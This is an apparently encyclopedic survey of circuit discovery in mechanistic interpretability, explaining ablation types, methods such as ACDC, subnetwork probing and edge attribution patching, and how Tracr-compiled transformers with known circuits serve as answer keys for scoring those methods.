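# Transformers with known circuits as tests of circuit discovery

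## Circuits, circuit discovery and the lack of an answer key

Transformers with known circuits are neural networks whose makers decided in advance which internal parts would perform a task. Researchers use them to test circuit discovery, the automatic search of a network for the small set of parts that performs a particular task. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm inside a trained neural network by examining and altering its parts. The field needs these test models because ordinary training leaves no record of how a network solves its task, so researchers have no answer key for checking a claim that certain parts of a language model perform it.

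### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how well it would come next. The model first turns each input token into a vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation as a residual stream, a running vector at each position to which each layer adds. An attention head adds a weighted mix of the contents of the current and earlier positions. An MLP block, a small feed-forward network, adds a non-linear function of the vector at a single position. The final logits are therefore, apart from a normalisation step, a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the input token.

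This additive form lets researchers draw the model as a graph in which the nodes are components and each edge is the path by which one component's output reaches a later component's input through the stream. An output stays in the running sum, so edges also join components many layers apart. GPT-2 small, the 2019 language model that this field has studied most, has 12 layers of 12 heads and one MLP block each, or 156 components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. The number is so large because every earlier component feeds three inputs of each head. These are the query and the key, which determine which positions the head attends to, and the value, which determines what it copies. A head in the last layer has 432 incoming edges, three from each of 143 earlier components and three from the token embeddings.

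A circuit is the subset of components and edges that performs a given task. A task here consists of clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts that call for a different answer, and a numerical measure of the behaviour. For subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet" and measure how much more probability the model gives to verbs that agree with the subject than to verbs that do not. To test a proposed circuit, they run the model on the clean prompt but send corrupted activations along every edge outside the circuit, so each component's input is the sum of clean outputs from circuit edges and corrupted outputs from all other edges. If the measure stays about the same, the circuit is faithful to the model's behaviour.

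*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit used most often as a reference. The paper studies how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It traces the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that a name occurs twice, others keep later heads from attending to the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

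### Three ways to disable a component

Nearly all evidence about circuits comes from overwriting a component's activation during a run and observing the output. The replacement value matters a lot. For example, suppose a toy model reads four letters and returns the fraction that are x. One head counts the x's, and a later MLP block divides the count by four.

An interchange intervention, also called resample ablation, replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. On "a x b x" the head writes 2 and the model returns 0.5, while on "x x x b" the head writes 3. If the model returns 0.75 when run on "a x b x" with the head's output set to 3, the count reaches the output through this head. If it still returns 0.5, the output does not depend on the head for this pair of inputs.

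Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. If the average count is 1.6, the model returns 0.4 whatever the letters are. Mean ablation removes information that varies over the dataset and keeps what is constant, so what it removes depends on the dataset. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that one name occurs twice.

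Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and the toy model then returns 0. The choice of zero is arbitrary, which causes problems for components that never vary. Suppose another MLP block writes 5 on every input and a later component relies on that 5 as a fixed offset. Interchange interventions and mean ablation both replace 5 with 5 and change nothing, but zero ablation breaks the output. Whether this block counts as part of the circuit depends on the method. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and suspected that offsets of this kind were the cause, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls the mean slightly more principled than zero for a similar reason.

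Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), found that varying the metric and the way of corrupting the input can lead researchers to different interpretations. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), point to earlier evidence that changing the type of ablation can even reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods.

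### How the automatic methods work

Manual circuit analysis is very slow, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives as a reason to automate it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) breaks the manual work into steps: choosing a behaviour and a metric, choosing how finely to divide the model, and repeatedly overwriting activations until only the necessary connections remain. Its ACDC algorithm automates the last step.

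ACDC takes the graph, the clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ. It starts with the whole graph and works back from the output towards the input. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time. It sends the corrupted activation along the edge, reruns the model, and computes the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than τ, ACDC deletes it permanently. The result is the remaining subgraph, which is smaller when τ is higher. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC needs one run of the model per candidate edge. The order in which it tests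 the edges can also affect the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one experiment.

Subnetwork probing replaces the one-by-one search with gradient descent. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) introduced it to look for linguistic information in a model by masking weights, neurons or layers to zero. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits. Each component gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which blends its clean activation (at 1) with its corrupted one (at 0). Training changes only the masks, not the model's weights. The loss is the KL divergence from the full model plus a coefficient λ times the expected number of nonzero masks, so a mask stays above zero only if setting it to zero would raise the divergence by more than it lowers the size penalty. After training, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the parts with a mask of 1 form the circuit.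 The node version has one mask per component, and the edge version has one per edge. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) tested both.

The masks must be trainable by gradient descent and still able to reach exactly 0 and 1. For each mask, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes S = σ((log(U/(1 − U)) + θ)/β), where θ is the trainable parameter, β is a temperature, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The mask is then Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2·S − 0.1)). Z is exactly 0 when S is below about 0.083 and exactly 1 when S is above about 0.917. Between those values Z increases with S, so gradient descent can train θ.

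Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once, without measuring any of them. It uses clean and corrupted prompts and a loss based on a task metric, and requires only one forward run on the corrupted prompt and one forward and backward run on the clean prompt. For an edge from component u to component v, let a be the output of u on the clean prompt, a′ its output on the corrupted prompt, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v on the clean run. The edge's score is (a′ − a) · g, a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if only that edge were corrupted. EAP keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

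EAP's linear approximation can be inaccurate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared EAP's scores with the effects of real interventions on a small model that completes Python docstrings. The two agreed only weakly (R² = 0.27), and EAP overstated the effects by a factor of about two. EAP also cannot use the KL divergence from the clean run's predictions as its loss, because on the clean run that divergence is at its minimum of zero and all its gradients are zero.

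EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues proposed, uses the same inputs as EAP but takes the gradient at several points instead of one. It blends the token embeddings of the corrupted and the clean prompt in m equal steps, runs the model forward and backward at each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by a′ − a as before. For example, suppose a model's only activation is a number z, with z = 2 on the clean prompt and z = 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss is max(0, 1 − z). Corrupting z raises the loss from 0 to 1. The loss is flat at z = 2, so EAP's score is −2 × 0 = 0, and the method would discard an edge that determines the loss. With five steps, EAP-IG takes gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, which are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.4, so the score is −2 × −0.4 = 0.8, close to the true change of 1. Hanna and colleagues found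 five steps enough in practice. A variant by Marks and colleagues blends the outputs of components rather than the input embeddings; Hanna and colleagues report that it runs more slowly and performs about as well. Gupta and colleagues cite this variant for their own tests.

### Scoring a method edge by edge

Each of these methods has an adjustable parameter, which is τ for ACDC, λ for subnetwork probing, and the number of edges kept for EAP and EAP-IG. Given an answer key, one can treat the method as a classifier that labels each edge as in or out of the circuit, and evaluate it at every parameter setting.

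Suppose a graph has 20 edges, 4 of which belong to the circuit. At some threshold, a method keeps 5 edges, 3 from the circuit and 2 from outside it. The true positive rate is the share of circuit edges kept, 3/4 = 0.75. The false positive rate is the share of other edges kept, 2/16 = 0.125. These two rates give one point on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) as the threshold varies from keeping no edges to keeping all of them. The area under the curve, the edge AUROC, is 1 if some threshold separates the circuit perfectly from the rest and about 0.5 if the method guesses.

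This score depends on the convention for joining the points. With only the point above, straight lines to the corners give an area of 0.81, while the pessimistic steps that Conmy and colleagues draw give 0.66. When circuit edges are rare, the false positive rate also makes a method look better than it is. The IOI reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues used has 1,041 of the graph's some 32,000 edges, so a false positive rate of 0.125 means roughly 3,900 wrong edges, nearly four times the size of the circuit.

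The node version of subnetwork probing returns components rather than edges, so its output has to be converted before the comparison. Gupta and colleagues count an edge as found when the method keeps the components at both ends. This is a simplification, as they say, since a model may use two components without using the connection between them.

### Why hand-found references are a weak key

The first evaluations took their answer key from the small amount of earlier manual work, because nothing better was available. Conmy and colleagues assembled five tasks with complete circuits, but only three of those circuits came from manual analysis of trained language models. The other two belonged to tiny models compiled from known programs. Syed and colleagues tested EAP on the same three manual circuits. Each of the three took a research project to find. Wang and colleagues, for example, worked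 back from the output of GPT-2 small one class of heads at a time and ran separate experiments to establish what each class does. Their circuit covers one sentence pattern in a model that was already small by the standards of 2022.

The reference circuits are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit harder than most and report that it fails the most demanding tests. They left the MLP blocks out of their analysis, though the model cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits they used as ground truth probably include unnecessary edges and lack important ones, and Gupta and colleagues later found components outside the IOI circuit that had larger effects than some inside it. Because of such errors, a method loses points for finding a real connection that the manual work missed and gains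 points for repeating a mistake.

The methods also rely on the same main technique as the researchers who wrote the answer key. Wang and colleagues found their heads by replacing activations with those from another prompt and tracing paths backwards from the output, and Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as an automation of that procedure. Any agreement between ACDC and a hand-found circuit is therefore partly due to their shared technique. This could be the biggest problem when components are redundant. GPT-2 small contains "backup" name movers that take over the copying only when the regular name movers are knocked out, so intervening on a backup head while the regular ones are intact may show little effect. Wang and colleagues noticed the backup heads because they had knocked out the regular ones. If both the researchers and the algorithm had missed them, the algorithm's score would not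 have been lower.

Syed and colleagues found that EAP beat ACDC on two of the three manual references, although EAP only approximates the kind of intervention that ACDC carries out in full. They call this result surprising and list the imperfection of human-found circuits among the limits of their measurement. EAP's errors may happen to be harmless for ranking edges, or the references may favour EAP by accident. Comparing the methods on three circuits of uncertain quality is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

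An alternative to comparing circuits with an answer key is to measure faithfulness alone. Hanna and colleagues recommend this after finding that EAP and EAP-IG circuits can overlap about equally well with a reference and still differ in how well they preserve the model's behaviour. This avoids errors in the references but has its own problems. Faithfulness depends on the choice of ablation, and it favours methods that optimise something close to it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that on models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79–99%. ACDC prunes by how far the output moves under the same kind of ablation used to measure faithfulness. A more serious problem is that a search can produce a subgraph that behaves well without being the mechanism. When Conmy and colleagues ran the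 methods on "reset" networks, controls that lacked the trained model's ability at the task, subnetwork probing with zero ablation still managed to optimise its objective. They took this as a sign that the method is somewhat prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

### What a better key requires

The makers of a test model must know exactly which edges are in its circuit, and they must know this from how they built the model. If they learned it from interventions on the finished network, the test would be circular in the same way as tests against the manual references.

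Changing a component outside the circuit must also leave the model's output unchanged. Otherwise the model has a second way of doing the task that is missing from the answer key, and a method is penalized for correctly reporting it.

Finally, the test model should resemble one that ordinary training produces. EAP and subnetwork probing use gradients, and a network with unusual weights can have unusual gradients, so a method may do well or badly on it for reasons that would not arise in a language model. This requirement conflicts with the requirement that the rest of the model be inert, because trained models have backup heads and small contributions from many components, and a model without them is less natural. Tracr compiles a program into transformer weights, which gives a known circuit but loses most of the resemblance to a trained model. Strict interchange intervention training is meant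 to teach an ordinary-looking transformer to follow only a chosen circuit.

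## Compiling a program into transformer weights

A compiler can give a transformer a known circuit without any training. A researcher writes a short program for a task, and the compiler sets every weight so that the network carries out the program's steps. Because the program specifies which quantities depend on which others, the researcher knows the circuit in advance. The programming language must contain only instructions that a transformer can execute.

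### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced such a language, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Every variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry per input position. Functions called sequence operations, or s-ops, produce these sequences. The simplest are `tokens`, which returns the input, and `indices`, which returns the positions counted from 0. On "hello", `tokens` gives h, e, l, l, o and `indices` gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

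An elementwise operation computes each entry of a new sequence from entries at the same position. For example, 3 × `indices` is 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 on "hello". An MLP block also works on one position at a time, so elementwise operations correspond to MLP blocks.

Moving information between positions takes a pair of operations, select and aggregate, which together correspond to an attention head. Select compares a sequence of keys with a sequence of queries under a yes-or-no condition. The result is a selector, a matrix with one row per query position, one column per key position, and a 1 wherever the condition holds. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, give a small example. On the input "abc", let the keys be the positions 0, 1, 2, let the queries be the constants 1, 0, 2, and let the condition be that the key is smaller than the query. The selector is then

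```
1 0 0
0 0 0
1 1 0
```

For each row, aggregate averages the values of a third sequence in the selected columns. If that sequence is 10, 20, 30, the top row selects only 10, the middle row selects nothing and returns the default value 0, and the bottom row averages 10 and 20 to get 15. The result is 10, 0, 15.

To reverse a string, a RASP program selects, for each position, the position equally far from the other end (key = length - 1 - query) and aggregates `tokens`. The `selector_width` operation counts the ones in each row of a selector. If the selector marks equal tokens, `selector_width` returns 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 on "hello", the number of times each letter occurs. RASP has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

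A RASP program determines the size of a transformer that can run it. Each aggregate needs a head in a layer after everything it depends on, and each elementwise operation goes into the earliest MLP block where its inputs are available. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of these sizes on eight tasks, and the best networks for seven of the tasks had test accuracy above 99.5%.

The trained networks did not always use the program's method, though. On string reversal, the second-layer head matched the program's selector, but the first-layer head seemed to compute the input's length differently. The sorting program needs two layers, yet one-layer networks averaged 99.0% accuracy. They appear to have exploited the small alphabet by counting how often each token occurs. A RASP program is therefore one way for a transformer to do a task, and gradient descent may find another. When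 Weiss and colleagues added a loss that rewarded the program's attention patterns, networks trained on three of the harder tasks learned similar patterns and kept accuracy above 99%.

Their tool derived layers and heads from a program, but they considered the conversion into concrete weights out of scope.

### Tracr's encodings and its six steps

RASP had no compiler until Lindner and colleagues wrote Tracr. It compiles programs in a slightly restricted version of RASP into the weights of a decoder-only transformer, the same family of architectures as GPT-2.

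The compiler can encode each variable in the residual stream in two ways. A categorical encoding is a one-hot vector, so a variable with five possible values gets five dimensions, exactly one of which is 1 at any position. A numerical encoding uses a single dimension whose magnitude is the value. Numerical encodings take less space and can be averaged, whereas the average of the categorical vectors for "a" and "c" is half of each, which represents no token. The programmer marks each s-op as categorical (the default) or numerical.

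Compilation then proceeds in six steps.

1. Tracr traces the program into a directed graph. The sources are `tokens` and `indices`, the sink is the output, and every operation in between is a node.
2. It works out which values each node can take. The vocabulary and the maximum input length are finite and the program is deterministic, so every set of values is finite. For a program that computes the share of x's so far, with the vocabulary {x, y} and at most three letters, the possible outputs are 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1. The sets may include values that never occur but should not miss any that do.
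3. It translates each node separately, turning elementwise operations into MLP blocks and select–aggregate pairs into attention heads.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers. Attention and MLP layers alternate, and each block must come after the blocks it depends on. Finding the smallest arrangement is a hard optimisation problem, so Tracr uses heuristics based on the longest path from the input to each node. The arrangement is always correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary.
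5. It builds the residual stream by giving every variable its own set of dimensions, orthogonal to all the others. A variable keeps its dimensions in every layer, even if the program uses it only once.
6. It merges blocks that run in parallel in the same layer, splits the attention matrices into separate query, key, value and output weights, and writes everything into a standard transformer implementation.

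Until the last step, Tracr represents the model in an intermediate language called Craft, which DeepMind's code repository describes as a small linear algebra library with named dimensions. The names are kept through compilation, so a researcher can tell which variable each dimension of the finished network holds.

### How the blocks work

An MLP block with a categorical input is a lookup table. The simplest construction has one hidden unit per possible input value. Since the input is one-hot, exactly one unit is active, and its output weights hold the table's entry for that value. A function of two variables needs one hidden unit for each pair of values. A ReLU unit, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise, can detect a pair if it has weights of 1 on both values and a bias of −1. Its input is then positive only when both values are present.

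When the input and output are numerical, the block approximates the function with a piecewise linear one. Its first layer sorts the input into buckets and its second layer assigns each bucket an output. Step 2 determines which inputs can occur, and the compiler places the buckets around them, so errors on other inputs do no harm.

Tracr compiles `selector_width`, which counts the selected tokens, into an attention head followed by an MLP block. The head attends equally to the w selected tokens and to a beginning-of-sequence token that Tracr puts in front of every input. It reads 1 from that token and 0 from the others, so its output x is 1/(1 + w). The MLP block then has to compute 1/x − 1 to recover w. If w is at most 3, x can only be 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 1. The block can start from 3 and subtract 1 for each of three thresholds that x exceeds, with one threshold between each pair of neighbouring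 values. It then returns exactly 3, 2, 1 and 0 respectively.

Attention heads require categorical keys and queries. Tracr stores the select condition as a matrix S with a row for each query value, a column for each key value, and a 1 wherever the condition holds. Because the query and key vectors are one-hot, multiplying them with S gives one entry of the matrix, which becomes the attention score. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights that always sum to 1, so if no key is selected and all scores are 0, the head would attend to every position equally. Tracr therefore gives the beginning-of-sequence token a score of 1/2, so that it receives the attention only when no other token scores 1. Tracr then multiplies all scores by 100, which gives selected tokens a score of 100, the beginning-of-sequence token 50 and the rest 0. After the softmax, the selected tokens share practically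 all the attention equally.

### A worked example

The running example of Lindner and colleagues is `frac_prevs`, which returns at each position the share of tokens so far that are "x". Weiss and colleagues had used a function of this kind to check whether parentheses balance. The program has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
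```

The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: six for the tokens (a, b, c, x, the beginning-of-sequence token and a padding token), five for the positions, and one that is always 1, used for example for biases. The other two hold the numerical variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

The model has two attention layers and two MLP layers, which alternate. The program needs an MLP block first and an attention head second, but every transformer block begins with attention and ends with an MLP. Tracr therefore places an empty attention layer (Attn 1) before the first MLP layer (MLP 1) and an empty MLP layer (MLP 2) after the second attention layer (Attn 2). On the input "xacx", the computation runs as follows:

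| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attn 1 | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| `is_x`, from MLP 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected in Attn 2 | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 |
| `frac_prevs`, from Attn 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | no change | no change | no change | no change |

MLP 1 is a lookup table that writes 1 for the token x and nothing for any other token. At the letter c, the head in Attn 2 gives a weight of 1/3 to each of the three positions up to and including its own, and averages `is_x` over them to get (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3. The output layer reads the result from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

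Other programs leave fewer layers empty. `pair_balance` subtracts the share of closing parentheses so far from the share of opening ones. Its compiled model has the same number of layers, because MLP 1 and Attn 2 compute both shares in parallel and MLP 2 does the subtraction, leaving only Attn 1 empty.

### Reading the circuit off the program

The answer key for `frac_prevs` follows from the dependencies in its three lines. An edge belongs to the circuit if one component writes a variable that the program makes the other component read. If tokens and positions are separate inputs, and each head has separate query, key and value inputs, the circuit has five edges:

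- from the token embedding to MLP 1, which computes `is_x`;
- from the position embedding to the query of Attn 2;
- from the position embedding to the key of Attn 2;
- from MLP 1 to the value of Attn 2, which averages `is_x`;
- from Attn 2 to the output.

The full graph has 32 possible edges: 6 into Attn 1, 3 into MLP 1, 12 into Attn 2, 5 into MLP 2 and 6 into the output. Of the 27 edges outside the circuit, 17 begin or end at one of the two empty layers. These layers write zero on every input, so ablating those 17 edges in any way has no effect. This makes a large part of the key easy to get right.

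The count depends on how finely researchers divide the model. Conmy and colleagues, who treat each head's query, key and value as separate nodes, draw the circuit for this program with 10 edges and the one for string reversal with 15. They also ran ACDC on individual neurons and residual dimensions, which divides the model more finely than their ground-truth circuits do. Some researchers label components instead of edges. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) counts a query, key or value as part of the circuit if it makes a non-trivial write to the residual stream. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) compiled programs with Tracr and converted each resulting circuit into edges with separate queries, keys and values.

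The weights can also contain links that the program lacks. The rule that gives the beginning-of-sequence token a score of 1/2 requires the key of Attn 2 to read the token embedding, which is not one of the five edges. This link affects programs with empty selector rows, but it has no effect in `frac_prevs`, where every letter selects at least itself and the beginning-of-sequence token never receives attention. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) leaves the beginning-of-sequence token out of its analysis and removes any component that is active only on that token.

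A harder problem is that the answer key depends on the type of ablation. The position embedding is the same for every input, like the constant offset in the earlier toy model, so only zero ablation detects the two position edges of `frac_prevs`. The circuit has five edges under zero ablation and three under interchange interventions. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position embeddings in their corrupted inputs, because otherwise ACDC recovered none of the parts that depend only on position. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives both the reversal program and `frac_prevs` two "ground truth" circuits, one for zero ablation and one for resample ablation. Discovery methods recover either circuit perfectly when they use the matching ablation.

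I think the program's dependencies are the better definition, since the head computes its pattern from positions. But a method that uses ordinary corrupted inputs cannot detect this dependence, so a fair test must either vary the positions or leave those edges out of the score.

### What compiled models leave out

Tracr guarantees that the compiled weights carry out the program, including any mistakes in it. The echo program in *Circuit Compositions*, for instance, had an accuracy of only 42% once compiled. Compilation can also be slow. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* dropped one of its 30 candidate programs because the program did not compile within the time limit.

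Tracr omits layer normalisation, which trained language models use to rescale the residual vector before each component reads it. A compiled model stores numbers as exact magnitudes, and rescaling would change them by an amount that depends on the rest of the vector.

Tracr also forbids most combinations of selectors, although RASP allows a program to join two of them with "and" or "or". A single head can implement "and" by adding the scores of two selectors. A token that satisfies both scores 2 and a token that satisfies one scores 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates them. The head can't implement "or" this way, because tokens with scores of 1 and 2 should receive equal attention, but the multiplication by 100 gives nearly all of it to the tokens with 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that no choice of attention matrix avoids this problem, except for very restricted selectors. A programmer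 can get around it by creating a variable that holds pairs of values, but combining two variables with 10 values each takes 100 dimensions. Even so, Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in Weiss and colleagues' paper after rewriting a few of them.

The range of computations is also narrow. RASP attention is all or nothing, and its programs return definite outputs, whereas circuits in language models often raise or lower the probability of a token. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a more powerful compiler, for a language that can express any computation. However, it compiles programs into a modified transformer that consists only of discrete attention, and circuit discovery methods are meant for a different architecture.

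The compiled model differs from trained models most in its weights. The 14 × 14 matrix that determines the attention scores in `frac_prevs` needs only 16 non-zero entries out of 196: 15 for the pairs of positions in the right order and one for the beginning-of-sequence token. The matrix that moves `is_x` into `frac_prevs` needs only one. Gupta and colleagues compared the weights of an MLP layer in this model with those of a transformer trained on the same task and found very different distributions. They argue that compiled networks are too unrealistic for tuning discovery methods. Every variable also has its own labelled dimensions, so a researcher can read the algorithm from the activations, which is not possible in a trained model. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the dimensions to hide the variables, and they consider passing a test on compiled models a minimum requirement for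 an interpretability tool.

Training may also lead to a different kind of solution. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained very small transformers to copy, flip and reverse strings of a's and b's, three tasks that have short RASP programs. The networks did well on the lengths they had seen, but their error rate rose almost immediately to nearly 100% on longer strings. A compiled reversal model works at every length up to the maximum its author chose, so the trained and compiled models reverse strings by different means.

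### Compressing a compiled model

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models denser by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They added a matrix W with D rows and d columns, where D is the stream's width in the compiled model and d is smaller. When a component writes to the stream, W projects its output down to d dimensions, and when a component reads from the stream, the transpose of W expands the vector back to D dimensions. Gradient descent trains only W.

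The loss has two equally weighted terms. The first compares the outputs of the compressed and original models, using cross-entropy for categorical outputs and squared error for numerical ones. The second sums the squared differences between the two models' vectors after each layer. This term is meant to make the compressed model follow the same steps as the original, as well as return the same answers. Training took 300,000 steps, or one to four hours on two CPU cores.

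On `frac_prevs`, the compressed model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14, and got worse below 6. Lindner and colleagues found that in a version with 8 dimensions, the token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept their own dimensions, while the other letters, which the task does not need, disappeared. The positions overlapped, an example of superposition that does little harm because only one position is active at a time. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions with the most variance, did not preserve the variables the task needs.

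The token x and `is_x` also shared part of their space, since they carry nearly the same information. When Attn 2 reads `is_x` from the compressed stream, it therefore also picks up some of the token x directly from the embedding. The program contains no such edge, so a discovery method that reported it would be wrong according to the answer key, even though the edge exists in the network.

The results on `sort_unique`, which sorts a sequence without duplicates, were less encouraging. For each token, the program counts the smaller tokens to find its target position, and a second attention layer moves the token there. For the input 3, 1, 2, the target positions are 2, 0 and 1. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8 (1 would mean they point in the same direction). Lindner and colleagues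 traced the gap to the target position, which the compiled model stores as a one-hot vector and the compressed model seems to store as a number along one dimension. A linear projection can do this by mapping each one-hot vector to a different multiple of the same direction. They concluded that the compiler's labels were no longer an exact ground truth, even though they had frozen all the original weights and penalised differences at every layer.

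Compression may not produce much superposition either. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used a similar projection with an added ReLU, which can cancel small amounts of interference between overlapping features, and estimated how many features each model represents. For reversal, the compiled model has 45 dimensions, but compressed models and transformers trained from scratch both settled at about 12 features. For sorting, both settled at 10. Most of what compression removed in these models was therefore unused space. Once there were only as many dimensions as features, further compression removed features rather than making them overlap, and eventually broke the model. Lindner and colleagues did see overlapping positions in `frac_prevs`, perhaps because their task and their way of measuring superposition were different.

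Compression also leaves empty layers empty. In `frac_prevs`, all the weights of Attn 1 are zero and stay frozen during compression, so the layer outputs zero whatever W feeds into it, and projecting that output still gives zero. Gupta and colleagues note that compressed models in general keep their original structure, with all-zero components remaining zero. The 17 edges that touch an empty layer in `frac_prevs` are therefore as easy to reject at 6 dimensions as at 14. Giving those components realistic weights while keeping them from affecting the output requires training the whole network.

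## Circuit discovery on compiled transformers

The circuit in a compiled model is reliably known, so a low score must come from the discovery method or the test set-up. Several methods have reached perfect scores on compiled models, and most of the low scores came from the set-up.

### The 2023 tests

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled models. One, which they call x-proportion, is the `frac_prevs` model that Lindner and colleagues describe. The other has three layers and reverses a list, turning 0, 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 0. The graph's nodes were the MLP blocks and each head's query, key and value.

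These models return numbers or lists instead of probabilities for the next word, so the KL divergence does not apply. Conmy and colleagues used the L2 distance from the correct output, which is the square root of the summed squared errors. On "a x b x" the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. If a reduced graph returned 0 everywhere, the distance would be √(1/4 + 1/9 + 1/4), or about 0.78. For the corrupted inputs, they shuffled the prompts to pair each one with a different prompt.

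The other two methods were subnetwork probing and an older pruning method, the head importance score for pruning (HISP). HISP multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted outputs by the gradient of the metric, takes the absolute value, and averages over the prompts. It then keeps the k highest-scoring components. The score is essentially EAP's calculation applied to whole components instead of edges. Conmy and colleagues ran all three methods with corrupted activations and again with zeros. The table gives the AUROC for edges and for components.

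| Method | Replacement | x-proportion, edges | x-proportion, components | Reversal, edges | Reversal, components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | corrupted | 0.679 | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.312 |
| ACDC | zero | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork probing | corrupted | 0.525 | 0.818 | 0.193 | 0.375 |
| Subnetwork probing | zero | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| HISP | either | 0.679 | 0.909 | 0.577 | 0.750 |

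With activations replaced by zeros, ACDC recovered both circuits exactly at any threshold above 0. With activations replaced by corrupted ones, it scored 0.200 on the edges of the reversal model. Conmy and colleagues write in their main text that ACDC did best on reversal, but in their table HISP scored higher there, at 0.577.

ACDC could score 0.200 without choosing any wrong edges. If a method finds 3 of the 15 circuit edges at every threshold and never adds a wrong one, its true positive rate is 0.2 and its false positive rate is 0. The pessimistic curve that Conmy and colleagues draw stays at 0.2 until the false positive rate reaches 1, so the area under it is 0.2. This is below chance, even though the method's only error is missing edges.

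*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* attributes the low scores to a mismatch between the answer key, which was based on zero ablation, and the tests, which used corrupted activations. All three methods scored perfectly in a rerun with a matching key. However, Conmy and colleagues randomised the position embeddings in their corrupted inputs, which should have made the position edges detectable. The mismatch therefore probably explains most of the low scores, but perhaps not all.

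Subnetwork probing also scored lower on edges than on components. With zeros, it scored 1.000 on components in both models but only 0.829 and 0.801 on edges, because converting components into edges keeps every edge between two kept components. In the 32-edge graph of `frac_prevs`, a method that identifies exactly the right components keeps 15 edges, 5 right and 10 wrong. Its false positive rate is then 10/27, and its pessimistic area is 0.63. The matched rerun avoided this by giving subnetwork probing one mask per edge and HISP one score per edge.

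### Edge Pruning and other later tests

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar et al., 2024) tests a new method on the same two programs. Like the edge version of subnetwork probing, Edge Pruning learns one mask per edge. In an ordinary transformer, all later components read the same residual stream. Edge Pruning instead stores each component's output separately and computes a separate sum for each receiving component, using the masks to blend clean and corrupted outputs. A second set of masks can switch off whole components, so an edge is kept only if both its own mask and its sender's mask are on.

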